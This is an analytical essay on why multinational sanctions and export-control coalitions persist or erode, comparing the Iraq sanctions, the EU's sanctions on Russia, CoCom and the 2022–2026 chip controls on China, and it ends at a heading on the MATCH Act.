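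Much of the smuggled oil went to Jordan and Turkey, which were friendly to Washington and depended heavily on trade with Iraq. Security Council members knew about Jordan's purchases from 1991 and let them continue, and American presidents waived the laws that would have cut off aid to both countries for breaking the embargo. The United States wanted the sanctions most, yet it tolerated violations by partners for whom strict enforcement would have cost too much. The cheap oil served as a side payment to these partners, but unlike cash from Washington, it also gave Iraq money.

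It is hard to tell how much of the erosion came from fading fear, because the three permanent members with less to fear also had more to gain from trade. Russian companies bought roughly 30 percent of the programme's oil, and the Iraqi government steered contracts to countries that supported it in the Council. Many governments also turned against the sanctions because of Iraqi civilians' suffering, whatever they thought of Iraq's weapons.

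Even so, weakened enforcement did not defeat the sanctions' original purpose. After the American-led invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of unconventional weapons and concluded that Iraq had not rebuilt its programmes. UN control of the oil account had kept most of the money from the Iraqi government, and inspectors had destroyed much of its unconventional arsenal in the 1990s. The Council lifted all but the arms embargo on 22 May 2003, after nearly thirteen years, so a dataset would record a long and unbroken sanction despite the weakened enforcement. Iraq's government had by then been overthrown, so the ending was neither of the two that Attia and colleagues distinguish.

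### The European Union and Russia, 2014–2022

The EU's sanctions on Russia, by contrast, lapse unless every member state agrees to renew them, and until 2026 most renewals lasted six months. The sanctions began in March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. That July, after the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, the EU expanded them by limiting Russian banks' access to its capital markets, banning arms exports and restricting technology for oil exploration.

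It is surprising that the sanctions survived twenty renewals. If each of the 27 members had independently had a 1 percent chance of vetoing each renewal, the chance of no veto across all 540 decisions would have been 0.99^540, or about 0.4 percent. For the sanctions to have had even odds of surviving, each member's chance of vetoing a given renewal would have had to be about 0.13 percent. Several governments disliked the sanctions far more than such a low probability suggests, so something must have made them vote against their inclinations.

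In *Consensus against all odds*, Portela and colleagues (2021) look to domestic politics to explain why EU states kept renewing sanctions on Russia. They treat each renewal as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with one another in Brussels and must also satisfy parties, businesses and voters at home. A government's win-set is the range of outcomes its domestic groups will accept, and agreement is possible where the win-sets overlap. They expected consensus to be easier if a hawkish state contains a group that dislikes the sanctions and a dovish state contains a group that favours them. They tested this on Poland, where the perceived threat from Russia was paramount, and Spain, where it was negligible, using interviews with officials from 2017 to 2020, opinion polls and trade statistics.

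In Poland, 68 percent of people polled in 2015 wanted the sanctions on Russia to continue. The opposition came from business, especially fruit growers, because Russia had been one of the largest buyers of apples and had retaliated with an embargo on European food. Polish exports to Russia fell by nearly $3 billion after the sanctions began. A former government member told the researchers that Poland could not have maintained its position without state support for the economy. The argument is that these losses pulled Poland towards its more moderate partners, so Russia's retaliation may have helped hold the EU together, although Moscow had meant to split it.

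Spain had lost less. Its exports fell by nearly $1.7 billion, and less than 1 percent of Spain's exports went to Russia in 2019. Only 10 percent of Spaniards polled in 2015 agreed with keeping the sanctions, and business was sceptical, but politicians of the main parties gave them moderate support. Spain faces separatist movements at home and does not recognise Kosovo, so its ministers found it awkward to excuse the seizure of another state's territory. A Spanish official also told parliament that the sanctions existed because France and Germany wanted them. The public took little interest, which left ministers free to go along with their partners.

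The Polish half of this explanation tells us little about renewal. A hawkish government that finds the sanctions too mild still prefers them to none, which is what a veto would produce, so Poland would have had reason to renew even if its fruit growers had been delighted with the policy. The dovish governments' consent is what needs explaining, and Portela and colleagues report "limited support" for their hypothesis in Spain's case, though their conclusion is firmer. Spain saw almost no threat but still voted for sanctions every six months, because they cost it little and obstructing its partners would have looked bad.

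Procedure also helped the sanctions last. A specialist working group of diplomats prepares the decision on most sanctions, but the heads of government kept the decision on Russia for themselves. The German chancellor and the French president would report on the Minsk agreements, which were meant to settle the fighting in eastern Ukraine, and the others would renew the sanctions without real debate. One diplomat thought it was "good that there is no discussion" in the working group, since a discussion would have revived the old divisions. Leaders complained about the sanctions at home and then voted for them, and the loudest complaints tended to come from countries that had suffered least. Good Authority's *The E.U. renewed its Russia sanctions last week*, written before the invasion of 2022, describes leaders preserving the consensus while softening the economic blow at home.

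### Bargaining over renewal since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 led the EU to extend the sanctions to much of its trade with Russia, and reluctant governments could then demand more for their consent. According to the Jacques Delors Institute (2025), a think tank, Viktor Orbán's Hungary had threatened at every renewal since 2022 to let all the sanctions lapse unless it received concessions.

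EU members kept bargaining over sanctions after Orbán's departure. *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (Liboreiro and Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the talks over the 21st sanctions package, which the EU adopted in July 2026. Greece, which has the world's largest merchant fleet, used its veto to reopen a ban on transporting Russian liquefied natural gas that all members had already accepted, and won permission for shipments to non-EU customers to continue after 1 January 2027. Bulgaria got the head of the Russian Orthodox Church and the founder of the oil company Lukoil removed from the proposed blacklist. Portugal and Germany blocked restrictions on Russian cod and pollock, and Austria obtained a promise of a later solution for a bank that had lost €2.1 billion in Russia.

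These concessions reflect different kinds of fatigue. Greece loosened a rule that was already law. Bulgaria, Portugal and Germany refused new burdens, which left the existing sanctions as strong as before. A senior official called the package, the 21st unanimous agreement, "a great sign of unity", while one diplomat said that common ground was getting harder to find and another that the Commission was running out of things to propose. Both views can be right if members are still willing to bear their current burdens but not much more.

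EU governments also reduced the opportunities for a veto. They renewed the economic sanctions for twelve months instead of six, to 31 July 2027, as the EU's diplomatic service announced in *Council extends economic sanctions for another year* (2026). That was the first extension of that length, according to Reform.news' *European Union Extends Russia Sanctions by One Year* (2026). In September the governments extended the separate list of more than 3,000 sanctioned individuals and organisations by 36 months, to 22 September 2029, which would have taken six unanimous votes under the old schedule.

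The longer term required a concession. Interfax-Ukraine's *EU Council extends sanctions over violations of Ukraine's territorial integrity* (2026) reports that members dropped the businessmen Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman from the list at the request of Slovakia, France and Luxembourg. Latvia had objected strongly, but it and Estonia abstained in the vote. The three Baltic states then put both men on their own national lists, according to Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026). The most frightened members again accepted a weaker rule than they wanted rather than risk the whole list over two names.

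The EU's sanctions against Russia were still growing in late 2026. In October foreign ministers added about 1,600 people and organisations, more than half of them connected with making ballistic missiles. Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026) describes this as the largest single expansion since the full-scale war began. The Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026) announcement of 16 November listed another 113, mostly for financing the war or supporting the "shadow fleet" of tankers that carry Russian oil around the restrictions. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* reports that a week later the Commission proposed extending a transaction ban to about 60 Russian banks and adding more than 70 ships. The proposal still needed every government's consent. UA.News' *The EU has approved a new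 package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) adds that the Commission had rejected an American proposal to resume buying Russian gas, so Europe was still enforcing sanctions after Washington had begun to look for a way out of them.

A long list of targets does not prove strict enforcement. Many of the newer measures exist because ships, banks and traders in other countries found ways around the older ones, and the tankers added to the blacklist had been carrying oil. But the EU is still trying to close the gaps, whereas the leading states knew of the largest gaps in the Iraq sanctions and left them open.

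### Purpose, fear or institutions

A security purpose explains the least. The sanctions on Iraq and on Russia both had one, yet the permanent members of the UN Security Council fell out over Iraq while smuggling grew. Shared fear explains more, though it seems to affect how much members will give up more than how long they cooperate. From 2014 to 2022 the EU maintained a fairly narrow package of sanctions on Russia, even though members such as Poland and Spain differed widely in how much they feared it. The EU accepted much heavier losses only after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine had alarmed nearly all its members. Public alarm in the G7 had receded by 2025, yet in 2026 EU governments renewed the sanctions for longer periods and added to the list.

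The formal rules cannot be the whole explanation either. Judging by them, sanctions that any of the EU's 27 members can end should be more fragile than sanctions that any of the Security Council's five permanent members can preserve. Instead, the UN's rules preserved the text of the sanctions on Iraq while enforcement decayed, and the EU's rules forced members to keep winning one another's consent. The EU's advantage was that its members deal with one another every week on budgets, farming and migration, so a government that wrecked the sanctions would suffer for it elsewhere, and one that only threatened to could be won over with an exemption. Drezner's finding that an organisation keeps members from going back on their commitments fits the European case well but fits Iraq poorly, since the UN had endorsed those sanctions too. The strength of an organisation's hold over its members therefore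 probably matters more than its endorsement.

On this evidence, European-style institutions best explain why sanctions endure, while fear affects how costly sanctions can become before members start asking for exemptions. Two cases are too few to be sure, particularly since one coalition consisted of neighbours in a common market and the other of nearly every state in the world. The cases also do not show how well fear can sustain sanctions without such institutions. CoCom, for example, had no treaty behind it and lasted until 1994.

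## CoCom: fear of the Soviet Union and export controls, 1949–1994

For forty-four years, the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). That was more than three times as long as the UN kept its trade ban on Iraq. CoCom had no power to punish a member and employed about twenty people in an annex of the American embassy in Paris. The members' fear of the Soviet Union rose and fell several times over those years, so we can see how far enforcement rose and fell with it.

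### How the committee worked

American, British and French officials planned CoCom in the late 1940s, as the Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic test added to their alarm about the Soviet Union. The most detailed early account is *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress. It reports that the founders settled the framework in November 1949 and probably never wrote the agreement down. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg began work in January 1950. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the membership to seventeen.

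CoCom's founders deliberately kept the committee informal because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against trade with the Soviet bloc (Lind and Mastanduno, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). West German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if members had to ratify it, because the French would not acknowledge it publicly and parliaments would have to debate the embargo. Securitization theory holds that exceptional measures depend on an audience that accepts them, but several CoCom governments preferred that their voters not consider the embargo at all.

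Members agreed on three lists of controlled goods: munitions, nuclear materials and equipment, and "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. Most disputes concerned this third, industrial list. For some goods on it, a member needed the other members' permission to make any sale to a communist country. For some it needed permission only above a set quantity, and for the rest it had to report the sale and monitor how the buyer used the goods.

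A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government to request an exception, and delegates in Paris considered these requests every week. Each exception required unanimous approval. So did adding an item to a list or removing one (Lipson 1999, *The Reincarnation of CoCom*). This rule favoured existing controls, because the most frightened member could veto an exception or a deletion and the least frightened could veto an addition. The EU's sanctions on Russia had the opposite default, since they lapsed unless members regularly voted to renew them.

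A veto in CoCom stopped only governments that chose to respect it. Members could declare a "national interest exception" and sell anyway, and a State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so about twelve times in thirty years. More often, a government did not bring an awkward sale to the committee, as when Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. Neutral countries, most importantly Sweden and Switzerland, could also supply what members withheld. Washington made side deals with those two, and later with Austria, Finland and South Korea.

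### The Korean War and the allies' reasons for cooperating

CoCom's lists were secret, but Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the length of the embargo list from published national lists and private interviews. OTA reproduces their figures.

| Date | Items on the embargo list | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | Founders agree on the framework |
| November 1951 | 270 | Korean War |
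| January 1952 | 285 | Korean War |
| March 1954 | 265 | Eight months after the armistice |
| August 1954 | 170 | After a review of the list |
| March 1958 | 181 | Before a further review |
| July 1958 | 118 | After that review |
| August 1965 | 161 | After the Berlin and Cuban crises |
| September 1969 | 156 | Start of détente |
| September 1972 | 151 | Détente |
| March 1976 | 149 | Détente |

CoCom's control list more than tripled between November 1949 and January 1952, then shrank by over a third over five months in 1954. From 1965 to 1976 it still held about 150 to 160 items, more than 70 percent above the 1949 figure. These counts are only a rough guide to what members gave up, because one item could be a single machine or a broad class of machines. In polls taken after 2022, fear of Russia followed a course similar to that of the list's length.

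After China intervened in Korea in late 1950, members set up a China Committee to run restrictions on China and North Korea. These were for a time stricter than those on the Soviet Union. Members, beginning with Britain, dropped this "China differential" in 1957, four years after the armistice. By the late 1970s some members were considering special treatment in China's favour. This worried West German officials, who thought CoCom might disintegrate unless it treated all communist countries alike.

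American aid may also explain the allies' cooperation in these years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act then threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc. In OTA's view, this economic leverage created CoCom and held it together in its early years.

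Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, *Economic Containment* (1992), disagrees. In Lipson's summary of the argument, the Europeans never believed the threat to cut off aid, because they knew that Washington cared more about Europe's recovery than about the embargo. Eisenhower administration officials worked with the allies to break the link between aid and export controls. Mastanduno attributes the allies' cooperation mainly to the Korean War, which brought their preferences closer to Washington's. The record partly supports both views. No president ever cut off aid under the Battle Act, and CoCom survived for almost four decades after 1955, when American aid fell below the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. But the embargo list shrank as the aid did. Fear may have kept the allies in the committee, while aid helped persuade them to accept such a long list.

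Lind and Mastanduno find that when American officials became more afraid, as they did after the Korean War broke out and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they wanted to weaken the whole Soviet "war economy" and pressed other CoCom members to control goods well beyond the military sphere. In 1950 the allies were more willing to agree because they were alarmed too. Afterwards Washington generally deferred to their wish for a short list, and CoCom worked reasonably well through the 1960s as a narrow embargo on militarily significant goods.

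Fear did little to strengthen controls on other goods, as an episode from November 1962 shows. The United States wanted to delay the Friendship pipeline, which would carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe, by stopping its allies from selling the Soviet Union large-diameter steel pipe. American officials took the proposal to NATO because they knew Britain would block it in CoCom. The Cuban missile crisis had ended only weeks earlier, so fear of the Soviet Union was presumably still high. The West German government forced its firms to cancel signed contracts, but Washington could not stop Britain, Italy or Japan from selling similar pipe. According to OTA, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry. Many Europeans suspected that Washington was really protecting American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil.

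### Détente and the growth of exceptions

Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s, barely changed the length of the embargo list, but requests for exceptions grew quickly. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $62 million in 1970 and $214 million in 1977. American consumer prices rose by about 80 percent from 1967 to 1977, so the increase was more than tenfold in real terms. The figures below, also from OTA, show the outcomes of requests in the years for which it has a full count.

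| Year | Requests | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 |

The remaining requests were still pending or had been withdrawn. American delegates objected to 30 of the 31 requests that CoCom rejected in 1977, yet about half of all approved exceptions in the 1970s were for American exporters. Other members therefore saw the United States block their sales most often while requesting the most exceptions for its own. Lind and Mastanduno report that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored CoCom altogether.

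Fatigue does not explain all of this growth. Computers made up half or more of the value of approved exceptions in every year from 1973 to 1977, and American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers. Some of the American exceptions must therefore reflect the industry's growth rather than a weaker will to enforce. American officials also deliberately relaxed controls to encourage the Soviet Union to agree to arms control. But the Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles.

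Unpredictable decisions in Washington annoyed the allies as much as strict ones. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, while his administration was protesting the trials of Soviet dissidents. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but a French firm eventually won the contract. West German officials told OTA that they could not understand such changes, and thought that licences to re-export American technology should not depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. Some French officials called CoCom a relic that was "against the spirit of detente". None of the governments that OTA consulted questioned the need to keep weapons from the communist countries, but they disagreed about other goods that might be useful to an army.

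In 1979, the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment expected little change in CoCom unless some event dramatically altered the allies' foreign policies. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December.

### Afghanistan, the Siberian pipeline and Toshiba

American officials had already begun to argue for wider controls. In 1976 a Defense Department panel chaired by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments recommended controlling products and also the knowledge needed to design and make them. The Pentagon then listed fifteen broad areas of technology critical to the American lead. Several allies objected that they had no legal authority to control "know-how". After the invasion, the United States urged CoCom's other members to tighten restrictions on personal computers, including ordinary commercial models. *The Economist* observed in 1984 that anybody could buy these computers "at a thousand different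 places".

Some of the trucks that carried Soviet soldiers into Afghanistan came from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment that officials had previously considered harmless. Members of Congress who opposed détente publicised such cases, and licensing officers learned that it was safer to refuse an export licence than to grant one.

Greater fear can therefore raise the cost of enforcement as well as the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers as before, that an ally gains 30 in protection from its controls at a cost of 10. A frightening event raises the benefit to 40, but the leader then persuades the ally to adopt a wider list that raises its cost to 16 and prevents little further harm. The ratio of benefit to cost falls from 3 to 2.5, so the ally is closer to leaving even though it is more afraid.

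The United States and its European allies disagreed over the Siberian pipeline, which was to bring Soviet natural gas to Western Europe. European governments wanted the gas and the export orders. They also believed that trade improved relations with Moscow, so that some of the trade Washington wanted to stop made the Soviet Union less dangerous. In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. In 1982 it extended the sanctions to pipeline equipment that European companies made with American technology.

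Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and an opponent of the Soviet Union, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Britain was losing jobs because of the sanctions while the United States went on selling wheat to the Soviet Union. The French foreign minister spoke of economic warfare against allies. European governments told their firms to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. Reagan lifted them that November. CoCom survived the dispute, which was over an American demand that went well beyond its rules.

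The evidence that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made the allies readier to cooperate is weaker than the evidence that the Korean War did. In 1950 alarm spread across the coalition, whereas the most visible change after 1979 was in Washington. Lind and Mastanduno argue that recurrent crises throughout the Cold War reminded the allies of the danger of war, but they write more about the allies' quarrels than about any new willingness to accept losses. Their account also relies heavily on Mastanduno's earlier book, so the two are not independent evidence.

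A scandal in 1987 exposed a different weakness in CoCom. Norway and Japan, two of the members with the most reason to fear the Soviet Union, had failed to police their own companies. Norway shared a border with the Soviet Union, and Japan had a territorial dispute with it. American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had propellers more advanced than anything Soviet industry had made before, and so quiet that NATO found the submarines much harder to track. Investigators found that the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which ended up in a Leningrad shipyard.

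Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but it changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar machines, also in violation of the rules. The French government excused the sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits, that détente had been "in vogue", and that CoCom "did not work very well". Lax enforcement in France, which was less anxious about the Soviet Union, had thus helped to undermine enforcement in Japan, which was more exposed, and the damage came to light only years later.

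### What the controls achieved

CoCom's controls did not stop the Soviet Union from remaining a dangerous military rival. A narrower aim was to preserve the West's technological lead. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging a programme he had run, and his estimate does not show how much of the lead the controls produced.

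With the help of documents from a Soviet defector, the Defense Department later calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. It blamed Soviet acquisition of Western technology. If the decline was steady, the lead in 1978 was about nine years, roughly twice the top of Mountain's range. The two estimates may cover different parts of the industry, but the large gap between them shows how uncertain such figures are.

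The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology despite the embargo. The KGB, the Soviet security service, created a directorate in 1963 to acquire it, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents worldwide were working on this. The deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. But a stolen machine does not come with the engineers, spare parts and suppliers that a legal buyer can expect. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in his study of Soviet technology imports that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint, because it delayed Soviet progress.

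The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study by an American expert panel, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the controls had not stopped the Soviet Union from fielding effective weapons, but had led it to use less sophisticated technology and to spend heavily on military research, using resources that might otherwise have gone to civilian purposes.

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economic system did more than CoCom to hold the country back. Factory managers had to meet production quotas and risked missing them if they adopted a new process. At one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and the number of turns. Soviet engineers could copy a Western factory, but by the time they had finished, Western industry had advanced. If the Soviet Union would have lagged anyway,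 each member's enforcement prevented less harm than officials supposed. Few governments could have known this at the time, and both hawks and exporters could use the doubt to support their positions. Lind and Mastanduno expect Chinese firms to make much better use of the technology they obtain.

### Cooperation after the Soviet threat receded

By 1991 the shared fear was disappearing. The National Academies panel found that the Soviet threat had diminished even though Soviet strategic forces were largely unchanged, because democratic forces had grown stronger in Soviet politics and Moscow's Eastern European allies had turned away from it. In Walt's terms, CoCom members now saw Soviet intentions as less hostile. The panel wanted far fewer controls on the Soviet bloc and doubted that members would easily agree on a new set of dangers.

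Cupitt and Grillot (1997), in *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, found that cooperation among the members grew stronger from about this point. It should have weakened if fear of the Soviet Union had been all that held them together. They assessed six categories of cooperative behaviour over two five-year periods, 1985–89 and 1990–94. Cooperation increased in most of the categories in the first period, during the last years of the Cold War, and in all six in the second.

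Cupitt and Grillot then compared three explanations. Realist theories predict that cooperation will decline when the threat recedes, because they hold that states cooperate on security mainly against a common threat or under pressure from a dominant power. Neoliberal theories hold that cooperation can continue, because an institution makes further agreements easier to reach once governments have built it. They concluded that a third explanation fitted better than these conventional ones. In this explanation, the members had come to identify with one another as a community of liberal states, and this identity supported their cooperation after the enemy had gone.

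Several other changes could have produced the same result. The Soviet Union existed until the end of 1991, so the later period includes two years when members still had some reason to fear it. Members also cut the industrial list heavily in 1990 and 1991, and a shorter list is easier to cooperate over. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced, which gave members a new fear. The Toshiba scandal may also have led to better policing. Another National Academies study, written while CoCom was still operating, described the committee's "rejuvenation in recent years" and some success in winning the help of neutral European countries.

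Cupitt and Grillot's finding therefore counts against the claim that allies cooperate on export controls only while they fear a common enemy. It is much weaker evidence on whether they would keep accepting heavy losses without that fear, because after 1989 the controls cost members less each year and no rival superpower was testing their resolve.

Members closed CoCom even as they were cooperating more. President Clinton and Russian President Boris Yeltsin discussed its future at their Vancouver summit in April 1993, and the United States proposed a replacement to its allies that summer, although according to one journalist, Germany had demanded CoCom's end. Members agreed on 16 November 1993 to phase it out, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Governments kept applying its controls at their own discretion until 1996, when the looser Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia, replaced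 it.

Lipson asks why CoCom ended when NATO, which had faced the same enemy, survived. CoCom could have adapted. It was already turning its attention to the spread of weapons to other countries, and its Cooperation Forum had begun to work with former target states before NATO set up a partnership programme for them. But its members worried more about losing business to foreign competitors, and many resented American dominance of the committee. Most important, in Lipson's view, Washington had come to believe that the embargo was hindering the growth of market economies in Russia and China and the conversion of Russian arms factories to civilian work.

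Lipson finds that no single theory accounts for both CoCom's end and the arrangement that replaced it. Realism can explain why CoCom ended, but not easily why its members joined their former enemies in a new arrangement without agreeing on whom it was meant to restrain. Neoliberals can point to benefits such as easier access to Western technology, but the members did not agree on the problem they were solving. The United States wanted to monitor and deter cheating, while the Europeans mainly wanted to align their policies. Lipson gives considerable weight to changing norms between states, which had made rules aimed at a named bloc hard to defend.

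A practical difference between NATO and CoCom may have mattered as much. NATO's members could keep their promise to defend one another without naming an enemy or giving up exports, but CoCom's members had promised to withhold goods from particular countries, and by 1993 they wanted those countries to prosper.

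## Unequal fear of China in the chip-control coalition, 2022–2026

Less than thirty years after CoCom closed, the United States asked some of the same allies to withhold technology from China, with no committee to settle disputes and no agreed view of the danger. Japan's government fears China much more than the Dutch government does, but both imposed controls on chipmaking tools within six weeks of each other in 2023. Shared fear therefore cannot fully explain why allies joined. By 2026 the allies were quarrelling with a US Congress that wanted much tighter controls and a US president who had let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China.

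### Building the coalition

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China AI chips above a set performance level or tools for making advanced chips, and it would normally refuse those licences. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories make such chips. The rules applied immediately to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, but they applied to ASML and Tokyo Electron only where a product relied on enough American technology. The American firms therefore risked losing sales to Dutch and Japanese competitors.

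In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to adopt their own controls but did not publish the terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. The Dutch rules followed in September and covered the more capable deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use light of a longer wavelength than the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines the Netherlands had kept from China since 2019. Neither government named China in its rules.

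Washington then kept widening its own controls, as Lind and Mastanduno describe. In October 2023 it adjusted the chip thresholds because firms had found ways around them, and it required licences for sales to 43 more countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking tools, and broadened the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The Biden administration exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the new rule on tools because they had controls of their own, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption rewarded cooperation, since an ally that policed its own exporters could keep American officials out of those companies' business.

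Some concessions weakened the controls directly. The Biden administration let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China with embargoed technology below the most advanced level. Lind and Mastanduno see this as putting the coalition's solidarity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness.

The newest grouping, Pax Silica, commits its members to less. The United States launched it in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia joined before the Netherlands, which attended the launch but waited to join with its European partners. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration in Washington on 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission.

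Sjoerdsma had gone to Washington mainly to argue against a bill that would let the United States block more of ASML's sales to China. His government hoped that Congress would regard it as a reliable partner and accept that the existing Dutch controls were enough, so his signature is poor evidence that the Dutch had become more afraid of China. Signing also required little of the Dutch, because they could seek other suppliers of minerals and components without telling ASML, their most valuable company, to turn away customers.

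### How afraid each government is

Official strategies and speeches show how differently six governments describe China. The trade figures are rounded from national statistics for 2024.

| Government | How officials describe China | China's share of goods exports | Part in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In 2022, the only rival with the intent and, increasingly, the power to reshape the world order | 7% | Leads the coalition |
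| Japan | "The greatest strategic challenge" (2022) | 18% | Licences for 23 types of tools |
| South Korea | A "key partner" for peace and prosperity (2022) | 20% | Its chipmakers run factories in China with American permission |
| Taiwan | A "foreign hostile force" (2025) | 32%, including Hong Kong | Licences for sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC since 2025 |
| Netherlands | The greatest threat to Dutch economic security (intelligence service, 2023) | Small, but 29% of ASML's sales in 2025 | Licences for DUV and other tools |
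| Germany | "Partner, competitor and systemic rival" (2023) | 6% | Its firms make optics and lasers for ASML |

In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, 53 percent of Japanese and 42 percent of Americans named China as the greatest threat to their country. In most of the European countries surveyed, more people named Russia than China. NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept makes a similar distinction, describing Russia as the most significant and direct threat to the allies and China as a challenge to their interests, security and values.

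Many analysts argue that Europe will not accept heavy losses to contain China. In Walt's terms, Russia is nearby and has shown its intentions by invading a neighbour, while the Chinese army is thousands of kilometres away. Governments that are rearming against Russia also have less money and attention for a second rival. The argument is persuasive, but Europe's problems with China and Russia are partly linked. In 2024 NATO leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war in Ukraine, and a European government could support chip controls because it is worried about Russian weapons.

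Fear of Russia also makes European governments dependent on American protection. A Dutch minister who is not very worried about Chinese AI may still want to avoid quarrelling with the country that guarantees Dutch security. In the decision rule, this dependence counts as an avoided penalty (P), not as fear of China (F). It would help hold the coalition together only as long as Europeans believed in the American guarantee.

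The East Asian governments are closer to China, but they fear different things. Japanese law allows the country to fight alongside an ally in a "survival-threatening situation", and in November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could amount to one. Her statement comes close to securitization, but it concerned a war over Taiwan, and officials can fear that war without fearing that China will build superintelligence first. South Korea's most immediate threat is nuclear-armed North Korea, and its government wants China's help in restraining Pyongyang.

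Taiwan has the most to fear from China and still sells it about a third of its exports. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip that had apparently reached Huawei through another customer. Taiwan's government, like those of Norway and Japan in the Toshiba affair, had failed to stop a sale that helped an adversary it had good reason to fear. American fear of China was also changing. Pew found that the share of Americans who called China an enemy fell from 42 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 treated China largely as an economic competitor, though it kept the aim of deterring a war over Taiwan.

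### Threat, trade and institutions

Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom had conditions for cooperation that mostly do not exist today. The conditions they compare are how far the members perceive the same threat, how much the target matters in their trade, and what institutions hold them together.

Some analysts consider China a more diffuse threat to America's partners than the Soviet Union was, and judge that the United States has more at stake in the security competition than its partners do. This fits the Netherlands and Germany, but it is doubtful for Japan and wrong for Taiwan, whose independence is at stake. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* instead describes a split in which the United States, Japan and Australia largely agree about China's intentions while Germany and France hedge. It attributes the hedging partly to Washington's volatility.

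The second condition has changed most. The Soviet Union traded little with the West, while China is central to the world economy. According to The SAIS Observer, 145 countries now trade more with China than with the United States, and the American share of world output has fallen from nearly 40 percent in 1960 to under 26 percent. The United States can therefore offer its allies less compensation than it could during the Cold War, and they have more sales to lose.

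China can also hurt individual members. In February 2026 its commerce ministry announced sanctions on 40 Japanese firms, citing Japan's growing military power. The other members of the G7 and the Quad (the United States, Japan, Australia and India) issued statements of concern but did not retaliate. China did not present the sanctions as a response to chip controls, but other suppliers could infer that a country China punishes would bear most of the damage alone. This raises R in the decision rule for every member, even those China has not sanctioned.

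CoCom's members ruled on exceptions together. The Wassenaar Arrangement has a common list, but each of its 42 members decides on its own exports, and Russia has obstructed updates to the list. The United States has therefore relied on unilateral rules and small-group deals. The Dutch and Japanese ministries each license their own firms' exports, and no joint body reviews whether one is more lenient than the other.

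European sanctions on Russia suggested that an organisation helps a coalition most when its members need one another in many other matters. The Netherlands belongs to such an organisation, the EU, but the United States does not. The EU gave the Dutch government company when it joined Pax Silica and later gave it allies against Washington. An institution that includes a coalition's followers but not its leader can make it easier for the followers to resist the leader together.

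### What the MATCH Act would require

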